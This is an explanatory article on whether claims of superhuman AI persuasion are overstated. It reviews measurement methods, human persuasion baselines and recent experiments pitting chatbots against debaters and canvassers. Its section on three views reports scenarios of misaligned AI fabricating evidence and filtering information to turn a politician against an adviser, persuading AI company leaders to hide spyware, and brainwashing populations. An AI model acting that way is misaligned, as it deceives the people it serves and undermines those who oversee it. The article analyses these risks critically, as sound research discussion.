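# Are claims of superhuman AI persuasion and manipulation overstated?

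## What persuasion, manipulation and superhuman mean, and how they are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most of it now comes from chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Company leaders, researchers and commentators have warned that these systems will soon persuade and manipulate people better than any human can. Whether the warnings are overstated depends on the evidence and on what "superhuman" means, because people have used the word for at least three very different feats.

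### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by giving them reasons or information they can weigh. The Oxford academic Felix Simon (2026) stresses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the listener can inspect the reasons and reject them. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or by bypassing or exploiting their judgment.

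The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. If he points out an advantage she had overlooked and leaves the decision to her, he is persuading her. If he makes her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his advice, he is manipulating her, which in this case is commonly called gaslighting. Other examples of manipulation in the entry include guilt trips, nagging and threats to sulk.

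Philosophers disagree about what the tactics on that list have in common. Some think manipulation bypasses reason, as people (probably wrongly) imagine subliminal advertising does, but then none of Irving's tactics would count, because Tonya keeps thinking throughout. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Gaslighting fits that definition well, but nagging does not, since it is hard to miss. Other accounts treat manipulation as a form of trickery or pressure. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) calls telling manipulation from persuasion both important and difficult.

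A true but selective argument is hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Suppose a chatbot arguing for a cap on rents gives a tenant twelve accurate facts in favour and leaves out two good studies that point the other way. The tenant can check and weigh every fact, but the chatbot has chosen which ones the tenant sees. One defence is that every presentation has to select. A surgeon, for example, must mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply, which is that passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

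Whether the rent case counts as manipulation probably depends on whether the tenant knows that the chatbot is arguing one side. A barrister's selective speech deceives nobody, because everyone in court knows the barrister's role. The same speech from an adviser who poses as neutral is much closer to manipulation, and the philosopher Radim Belohrad attributes the wrong to the hidden intent.

A ten-point change on an attitude scale looks the same whether an honest argument or a lie produced it, so a large effect shows that people were influenced but not whether the persuasion was honest. To find that out, researchers have to examine the conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used software to extract each factual claim from the persuaders' messages and check it by web search.

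### Three meanings of "superhuman"

A superhuman persuader could be one that persuades better than an average person, better than the best human persuaders, or well enough to get almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has varied about as widely in how it uses the word "superhuman".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking catastrophic risks, graded persuasion on four levels. "Low" meant no better than a low-quality article. "Medium" meant typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" meant the effect of a "country-wide change agent". "Critical", the only level that OpenAI described as superhuman, meant convincing almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. AI News reported that OpenAI elsewhere counted a model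 as superhuman if it ranked at or above the 95th percentile of human responses, a standard that about one in twenty human responses also meets. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI later moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

Evidence that AI is more persuasive than even the best people cannot show that almost nobody could resist it, because comparing persuaders with each other does not measure how well their audience can resist. If the best door-to-door seller in a country signs up 6 of every 100 households and a machine signs up 9, the machine outsells every person in the country, but 91 of every 100 households still refuse.

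In the strongest comparison so far, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded championship debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. However, 52% of the people who began opposed to the AI's position did not end up supporting it, and the largest sacrifice anyone made was giving away a £1 bonus. To show near-irresistible power, an experiment would have to find that nearly everyone changes their mind on an issue where doing so harms them, and then acts on their new view.

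AI persuasion could do harm without being superhuman in any of these senses. OpenAI defined its levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could produce at almost no cost, and compared a "Medium" model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A model with ordinary persuasive skill that can run constantly at almost no cost raises a different concern from an exceptionally persuasive one, and assessing it requires different evidence.

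### How researchers measure persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues used a design typical of good recent work. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy by answering three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average served as the measure of their attitude. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuader or to a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions again.

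Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from luck, in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else that might affect the result. The control group shows how far attitudes drift when nobody argues. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (after − before, among the persuaded) − (after − before, among the controls)

If the persuaded group rises from 40 to 51 and the control group from 40 to 41, the effect is 10 points. Researchers usually estimate this difference with a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting attitude. People who have just heard an argument may report agreement out of politeness, and comparing them with people who had a neutral chat doesn't reveal this. Some researchers avoid this problem by presenting the later surveys as unrelated to the conversation.

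Estimates vary by chance from sample to sample, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around the effect. If they repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the same study, members of the public who acted as persuaders moved attitudes by 4.7 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

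Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is 2 points.

Good studies are also preregistered. Before they see any data, the researchers publicly record what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that they cannot search for a favourable result later. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments, but not the follow-up survey months later.

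Some evaluations don't measure whether people change their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for rating one of its models mainly on how persuasive its messages seemed to human raters. People's judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely match how much it persuades them, so such a rating could be far too high or far too low.

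### Why a 10-point shift does not mean that 10% changed sides

In an invented town, 100 residents rate a planned tram line from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), with 50 as the dividing line. The average shift in each row below is 10 points. For simplicity, the control group's ratings do not change.

| What happens | Before | After | Residents who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone softens a little | All 100 at 25 | All 100 at 35 | 0 |
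| A few convert outright | All 100 at 25 | 20 at 75, 80 still at 25 | 20 |
| Everyone was nearly undecided | All 100 at 45 | All 100 at 55 | 100 |

Readers cannot tell these towns apart from the average alone. Simon compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. The first row shows this kind of shift. Some papers call points on the attitude scale "percentage points", which is confusing because that term usually means a change in the share of people who hold a view.

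Chen and colleagues reported one experiment both ways. They showed Americans a three-minute video in which a teacher argues that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the cheaper tuition that state colleges offer residents. Average support across three related questions rose by 0.35 on a five-point scale, about 9% of the scale's range. The share of people who supported the tuition policy itself rose by about 13 percentage points, and a headline could accurately report either result.

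### What human persuaders achieve

Political scientists have measured human persuasion for decades, and the effects they find are mostly small. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, run with 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential race. Participants saw either campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial. The average campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

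Coppock and colleagues found little sign that advertisements work strongly on some people and backfire on others, which is a popular explanation for small average effects. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and promotions, and inside and outside battleground states. They also worked out that if journals had printed only the statistically significant results on candidate favourability, readers would have seen four, including one large success and one large backfire. Theorists would then have tried to explain patterns that were mostly noise.

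The effects measured in real campaigns are, if anything, smaller. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments (experiments on voters in everyday life) and added nine of their own. Their best estimate from the pooled studies was that contacting voters by mail, phone, doorstep visit or advertisement in the last two months before a general election wins over about 1 in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Contact had an effect of about 3 percentage points in ballot measures. It also often seemed to persuade voters many months before a general election, but that effect faded before polling day. Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effect near general elections to party labels, which already settle most voters' choice, and to voters having heard the arguments by then.

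So there is no single human baseline. The teacher's video, made without AI, moved opinion about seven times as far as the average presidential advertisement. Chen and colleagues chose the video because it had done well in earlier research, and few people have spent a year hearing both sides of the debate over tuition rules. An AI that shifts views on an obscure policy by several points has not been shown to persuade better than presidential advertisements, because views on presidential candidates are harder to change.

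Long doorstep conversations are the best-known exception to the small effects. In Miami, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent 56 canvassers to talk to voters for about ten minutes each about prejudice against transgender people, while a comparison group talked about recycling. The experiment covered 501 voters. Those in the persuasive conversations became about 10 points warmer on a "feeling thermometer", a standard 0–100 rating of a group, and the effect lasted at least three months. The result for support for a law against discrimination depended on the wording of the survey question. The groups showed no difference at first, but a gap of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale appeared once the researchers defined "transgender" in the question.

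Larger follow-up experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments on immigration and transgender people, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, that found effects of 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. In the immigration experiment, the average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. Persistence, the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure weeks or months later, was high. The effect on policy views was 0.11 standard deviations after a week and 0.08 after three to six months. The canvassers had swapped personal stories with voters and listened without judging. When they delivered only the arguments, they had no detectable effect. This contrasts with later chatbot experiments, in which facts seem to account for most of the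 persuasion.

These doorstep figures also include people who barely took part. About 70% of the voters who came to the door and were due to have the full immigration conversation finished it, but the estimate of 0.08 also counts those who didn't. Kalla and Broockman put the effect at 0.12 among those who got as far as giving their opinion. A canvasser's result therefore depends partly on uptake, the share of people approached who enter into a conversation. Chatbot experiments mostly pay people who have already agreed to talk, so comparing their results with a canvasser's effect on everyone who opened the door makes chatbots look better than they would in a like-for-like comparison.

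## Three views of how much power AI has over people

People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about how much power AI has over people. Some hold that superhuman persuasion is near or already here. Others, including Simon, think chatbots argue well but that this matters less than it seems, because most people aren't listening and many of those who are have already made up their minds. A smaller group worries about dependence. They expect people to believe an AI because it has usually been right, even if it argues no better than a person.

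### Superhuman persuasion is near or already here

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) quoted the writer Wei Dai, who imagined software that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and audience. Kokotajlo called the essay speculation, and its subtitle asked whether AI could take over without general intelligence or goals of its own.

The best-known forecast comes from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. In October 2023 he posted on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the forecast to show that the worry reaches the top of the industry. Altman gave no date and did not define "superhuman". A contest against the best human persuaders could settle whether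 he was right if he meant that AI would outperform them, but not if he meant the near-irresistible power that OpenAI's framework called "Critical".

The opposite order is also plausible. Human ancestors depended on persuading one another and had no need to prove theorems, so evolution may have brought people closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, made this argument and guessed that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion. But the commenter had doubts because language models already seemed able to write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. Mathematics has not lagged. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he and the company's chatbot,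 Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem. But Altman was comparing persuasion with general intelligence, of which mathematics is only one part.

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, posted on 19 October 2026 that "so many people" would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) explained that the term comes from gaming, where it means defeating an opponent with a single attack, and noted that Musk named no system that could do this and offered no evidence. According to El Cronista, Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, again without naming a model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars. Together, Musk's two posts suggest that the persuasive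 systems he fears may already exist.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the most detailed version in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January. He starts from "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use. If today's models can affect people this strongly, he argues, much more powerful ones could do far more, especially if they were part of people's daily lives and could study and influence them for months or years. He thinks such models would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude", and that a ruler could use them to keep a population loyal under repression that would otherwise provoke a revolt. Amodei shares the common worry that China could use TikTok for propaganda, but he thinks a personal AI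 agent that had interacted with someone for years would be far more powerful.

He also warns that companies in his own industry, some of which have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, could use their products to brainwash them. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to use their products for propaganda. Other scenarios in the essay don't require anyone to act maliciously. An AI might invent a religion and convert millions, or people might end up "puppeted" by a system that watches their every move and tells them what to do and say.

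Amodei's claims are about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought could be one or two years away or considerably further off. He does not claim that any risk in the essay is certain, or even likely.

Musk and Amodei agree about how large the effect could be but differ on how it would happen. Being "one-shotted" suggests that one encounter is enough, which an experimenter could test in an afternoon. The brainwashing Amodei describes takes months or years and works through familiarity and constant presence, which is close to the dependence view.

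Put at its strongest, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Running another copy of a model costs very little, and no copy gets tired or loses patience. Amodei expects millions of copies, working at 10 to 100 times human speed.
2. A chatbot talks to each person privately. It can answer the objection that this person actually has, which an advertisement cannot do, and nobody else is there to contradict it.
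3. It can learn a great deal about its user, including fears and loyalties that the user has never told a campaign or a salesperson.
4. It can learn from feedback by trying many arguments and keeping those that work.
5. Models keep improving at almost every mental skill that researchers can measure, while people's resistance to persuasion improves slowly, if at all.
6. So AI will persuade better than any human, and a strong enough version will overcome most people's resistance.

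The popular versions rely on the same premises. In a newsletter post, *Super Persuasion by 4th Quarter 2027*, Twyman emphasises that a model is always available and could analyse a user's hesitations and word choice within milliseconds, then adapt its style. Twyman offers no evidence for this. Unlike Altman and Musk, Twyman sets a date for the prediction, the fourth quarter of 2027.

Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it looks. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* proposed simulating a person, testing many arguments on the simulation and choosing whichever worked best. Another commenter thought such learning was possible but pointed out that the feedback is slow. A chess game can produce a result within minutes, but it may take weeks to learn whether someone really changed their mind. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could run a very large number of trials.

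Even if all five premises are true, they support only the first half of the conclusion, because an AI could outdo every human persuader and people could still resist it. A perfect chess player cannot win from a hopeless position, and talking a devout person out of their faith may be just as impossible. Defenders of the view reply that people with ordinary human abilities have founded cults and led revolutions, so the limit on persuasion must be fairly high. That is a good reply, but cult leaders did not rely on words alone. Charles Manson, one commenter's example, used drugs and power games on his followers.

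Researchers have also used the word "superhuman", usually in a narrower sense. Hackenburg (2026) previewed the contest between AI and elite human persuaders in a Cambridge talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion? The Science of Superhuman Persuasion*. In the talk, the word meant better than the best people available, a much weaker claim than Musk's.

#### Persuading the people in charge of AI

Some people argue that a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could also influence its own overseers. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI not yet able to act in the world on its own could convince humans to act for it. Amodei raises the possibility of AI running influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons. He also suggests that AI propaganda and surveillance might be enough to take over a country without a clear moment when its defenders would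 know to respond.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* makes the case in most detail. It argues that the heads of AI companies are the obvious first targets and would be easier to persuade than most people, because their careers select for people who expect AI to turn out well and everyone tends to favour what they helped to build. An AI that won over one of these leaders could hide spyware in the code that the company's models write for other firms, and could reach almost a billion people through chat. It would not have to succeed at the first attempt, because it could help many human allies at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. The essay's main historical point is that Lenin and Napoleon won enormous power with only human abilities, so an AI might not need to be much more persuasive than they were.

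The author also reports a friend's objection that many people already compete for power and that society, unlike software, adapts to new tricks, so people would notice strange events and push back. The author answers that revolutions still happen, and that an AI could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin waited for a war. This only partly answers the objection, because most people who set out to seize power fail, as the author concedes, and failure would be risky for an AI that depended on secrecy. For example, an engineer who refused to help it could show the conversation to a colleague.

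If superhuman persuasion is near, AI's lead over human persuaders should grow with each generation of models. AI should be able to change people's minds about things they care deeply about, such as religion, savings and party loyalty, as well as about obscure policies. In Musk's version, people would abandon important beliefs after a single conversation, while in Amodei's their beliefs would drift more slowly, and most among those who use one assistant the most. Investigators should also start to find people inside AI companies who relaxed a safeguard because a model persuaded them to.

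### Persuasiveness is the easy part

Felix Simon and the writer Karthik Tadepalli accept most of the laboratory evidence. Simon accepts that conversations with chatbots moved political attitudes by about 10 points on average in a UK study of more than 42,000 people, and that AI has beaten experienced campaigners at raising money. Tadepalli goes further and writes that the most advanced models are superhuman at persuasion "on paper", because they out-persuade the best humans researchers could find. Both deny that this gives AI comparable power in ordinary life. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and Tadepalli says the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion".

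Their argument, with the steps filled in, goes like this:

1. Nobody can persuade a person who isn't paying attention. Experiments mostly get round this by paying people to take part.
2. Participants also give the AI an unusually fair hearing. It gets to write long, coherent paragraphs, and Tadepalli thinks people treat it as a trusted source by default.
3. Outside experiments, many people already hold a view, and Simon considers shifting an existing view even harder than getting attention.
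4. Opponents can reply. They can use the same models, and friends, newspapers and party leaders all have their say as well.
5. Better arguments do little to remove these obstacles, so a large gain in persuasive skill produces a much smaller gain in influence.

The first obstacle, getting people to reply, limits how much persuasive skill can achieve. Suppose a chatbot texts 100,000 voters, 2% reply, and it persuades one in ten of those who reply. The campaign gains 200 votes. Doubling the share it persuades would raise the gain to 400. Even if it persuaded everyone who replied, the campaign would gain only 2,000.

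Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the words costs almost nothing, but the total saving is only a quarter to about a half because campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Kalla and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion, where the chatbot argues openly for a position throughout a conversation.

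Simon applies this reasoning to good causes too. A health service that wanted a chatbot to talk smokers into quitting, or talk people out of harmful conspiracy theories, would first have to get them to start the conversation. The obstacles limit AI's influence "for good and ill", and Simon expects them to last for the foreseeable future.

One weaker part of the argument is Tadepalli's suggestion that people who volunteer for these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of some, but people often join survey panels for the money and learn the topic only when they start, so volunteering is weak evidence of how firmly they hold a particular view. Small effects can also matter, since 200 votes can decide a close local election.

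The fourth premise also makes the view harder to test. If both sides use equally good persuaders, each may change many minds while the overall result stays the same, and an observer who saw no swing might wrongly conclude that nobody had been persuaded. Tadepalli avoids this problem by looking at the 2026 US midterm elections, where one party did most of the spending on AI advertisements. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements worked, that party should have done better than the polls suggested.

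The experiments also leave out some forms of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that AI's advantage probably does not extend outside the lab, but finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and deceiving people, as well as argument. The article sorts persuaders into rough tiers: the median human, the median professional, the human peak and, above them all, superhuman persuasion. Examples of the human peak include Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation, whose skills differ from those of a debating champion typing to strangers. Text experiments could therefore exaggerate AI's influence by guaranteeing it an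 audience, but they could also miss abilities that AI would show only over a long relationship.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out one of these possibilities. The essay covers AI that communicates information and opinions directly, not cases such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates what it recommends. That limit is sensible, because Tadepalli mainly wants to know whether good results in tests carry over to messy real tasks. But even if all the essay's evidence is correct, readers can learn little from it about AI that influences people without making an argument.

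If Simon and Tadepalli are right, AI should keep winning laboratory contests while its effects in ordinary life stay small. The gap should be widest where people can easily ignore a message and have held their opinion for years. Campaigns that rely heavily on AI should do about as well as similar campaigns that don't. A new model that is twice as persuasive in tests should make little difference unless someone also finds a better way to get people to listen.

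### The main danger is dependence

The attention problem largely disappears when people come to the AI themselves. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise the news or compare two job offers is already paying attention, and probably wants to be told what to think about at least some of it. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the AI safety researcher Cody Rushing (2026) argues that it will be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says", and that the difficulty will be noticing the rare occasions when it is wrong or lying. Rushing thinks people are mistaken to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman.

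Rushing imagines a busy politician whose AI wants to turn them against a trusted adviser. The AI has earned authority with the politician, who once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now tells the politician that the adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents send angry emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The think tank report and some of the emails are AI fabrications, but the politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

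The general argument has five steps:

1. A capable AI usually gives good advice, so people who follow it tend to do better than people who don't.
2. Checking takes time. People check a source less as it proves reliable, and those who insist on checking everything fall behind their competitors.
3. The same AI summarises documents, filters messages and helps colleagues write their memos, so it shapes the evidence that people would use to check it.
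4. A false or slanted claim from the AI looks just like its accurate ones.
5. An AI can therefore lead people to believe something false without being unusually good at arguing.

In a discussion below the essay, Rushing said that the AI's skill at persuasion might not need to be "that good", because most of its influence would come from trust and control over information. Rushing thinks such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning on an old adviser, but doubts that it could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. That much influence might be enough to lead the right official to make a sufficiently damaging decision.

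Rushing responds to the objection that governments will adopt AI too slowly for its power over people to matter by pointing out that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Another objection is that people are stubborn, especially about things they have reasons not to believe. Rushing replies that AI can satisfy most of the conditions under which people accept a claim. People tend to believe sources that have helped them before, views that those around them share, and claims that fit what they already think or promise them some advantage. An AI can present a request to a politician as good for constituents and for the politician's chances of re-election. The hardest obstacle for AI is a real determination to find the truth, which Rushing expects most officials to lack.

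The remaining objection is that other people, or other AIs, will expose the lie. Rushing doubts this because people often keep false beliefs after others try to correct them, and because an AI that filters someone's reading can leave out the correction. Competing AIs might help if they would contradict each other and someone had set them up to check each other's work. But a politician who watched two trusted systems disagree might distrust both, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. Rushing still suggests precautions, such as publicly testing models for lies and not letting all the copies in a government share one memory.

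A commenter on Rushing's essay doubted that this would be much worse than what already happens. The commenter argued that technical advisers often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases, and that politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, yet democracies have survived. Rushing replied that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do nearly all the important thinking themselves, while an AI could advise many of them at once and do much of the thinking as well.

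The commenter also objected to the word "persuasive", and preferred to describe the problem as a temptation to defer to AI because it is competent. That describes the general problem better. Trusting a reliable adviser is often wise, and is not in itself a sign of manipulation. The AI in Rushing's story does manipulate the politician, because it fabricates evidence and hides the other side, but depending on an honest AI could also do harm. If people stopped checking an AI's answers on moral or political questions, where nobody has a reliable way to test them, an honest mistake could spread to millions of users.

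Rushing notes that the blogger Dynomight came to a similar view after deciding that people are quite easy to persuade if an AI has enough of their time and trust. Dynomight added that such an AI could be completely honest and candid, and that opting out would be painful because everyone else would be using it.

This view is the hardest of the three to test now, because Rushing has in mind AI much more capable than today's. The essay grew out of role-playing exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. At the relevant point in the exercise, AI outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. Rushing also assumes that the model is trying hard to deceive people, either because a hostile government tampered with its training or because it seeks power for itself, and that nobody has taken precautions. If any of these assumptions fails, the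 danger is smaller.

Dependence requires none of them, and weaker forms of it should already be visible. Another commenter on the essay gave an example from the UK, where police banned Israeli fans from a football match partly on the basis of AI-generated evidence, including an earlier visit by the team that never happened. The police relied on this evidence without an AI having to argue for it.

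If dependence is the main danger, people should check an assistant's answers less the longer they use it, and so miss more of its errors. Their opinions should drift towards its answers even on subjects they never debated with it. A model's score in a persuasion contest should be a poor guide to its influence. The number of people who rely on it and the decisions they leave to it should be better guides. A short experiment with an unfamiliar chatbot would miss most of this, because participants have no time to learn to trust it. Studies of AI companions and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, come closer to the relevant conditions.

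### The factual questions in dispute

Better evidence on these questions would favour some of the views over others:

1. How far does AI out-persuade skilled people, and does it still do so when the task is something other than arguing about policy in text?
2. Does knowing a person well make an AI much more persuasive? Amodei's argument depends on this, while Simon accepts evidence that personalisation has added little so far.
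3. Will persuasive power keep rising as models grow and learn from feedback, or will it level off?
4. How much of the effect remains after several months, or when nobody has paid people to listen?
5. Do campaigns that use AI win votes that they would not have won otherwise?
6. Can an AI get people to act against their own interests, as Musk's forecast seems to require?
7. Do regular users stop checking what an AI tells them, and do their opinions move towards its answers even when it isn't trying to persuade them?

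## Whether AI persuades better than skilled humans

Until 2026, most evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Then researchers tested chatbots against championship debaters and professional fundraisers, and the chatbots were more persuasive. This seems to be largely because they can write so much in a few minutes, so it is unclear whether their advantage would hold outside written exchanges.

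### The record up to 2025

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Only seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons in total, met their criteria. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, that difference would be half a point.

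The results behind this average varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, which is unsurprising because the studies had little in common. In one, people read short pro-vaccination messages by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and rated how effective they seemed. In others, people argued back and forth with Claude. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message with no chance to reply. The literature search ended in May 2025.

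To find out what made the difference, Hölbling and colleagues put the model, the format and the topic into one regression. Conversations did much better than single messages, but the GPT-3 family also ranked above the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that a regression with five predictors and 12 data points can fit almost any pattern.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them in a chat window towards one answer, which the researchers had randomly chosen to be right or wrong. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the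 time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time.

Those percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with that of people who took the quiz alone gives a better idea of the effect:

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
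| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Human persuaders moved accuracy by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and Claude moved it by 12 to 15.

Claude's lead over the humans started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each quiz question, while the humans' success rate stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference. People seem to have learned to distrust the AI, which matters for forecasts that assume its influence will grow with repeated contact.

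Liu and colleagues tested a second model, DeepSeek v3, which was better at misleading people than the humans from the first experiment but had no clear overall lead over them. The study does not show that an AI could beat a professional, because the human persuaders were members of the public. They had a reason to try hard, but wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70.

### The contest with debaters and canvassers

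Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. They released the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November, giving it a narrower title.

In the first three experiments, a persuader argued for one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or banning social media for under-16s. The two sides alternated messages for up to ten turns, and the person being persuaded could leave after the second. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by supplying information. That strategy had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier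 study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points on a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who got through a four-round online persuasion tournament, which was also their practice | 5.6 |
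| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, who each had about five practice conversations with real participants | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations; they saw the issues seven days ahead | 5.9 |

The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour.

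The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points compared with the control group, so the AI they were compared with moved them by about 13. The debaters, the most successful human group, had about two-thirds of the AI's effect. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, which could have distorted the comparison, but AI was still more persuasive when the researchers assumed the pattern of dropouts least favourable to it.

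Surprisingly, canvassers who had held 10,000 conversations did no better than talented amateurs. The skilled groups differed by only about a point, so this could be chance. But canvassers learn to persuade face to face, and typing takes away much of what they are good at, such as exchanging personal stories, which Kalla and Broockman's canvassers relied on.

#### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

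Hackenburg and colleagues then built a coaching tool for the debaters, who had until then received no feedback on how persuasive they were. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After coaching, the AI's lead fell from 4.6 points to 4.1, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Handicapping the AI worked much better. The researchers limited its messages to an average of about 51 words and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, to match how the debaters had written in the first experiment. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0.

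Matching the length took some work, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers set a new target for each model every day, using this formula:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

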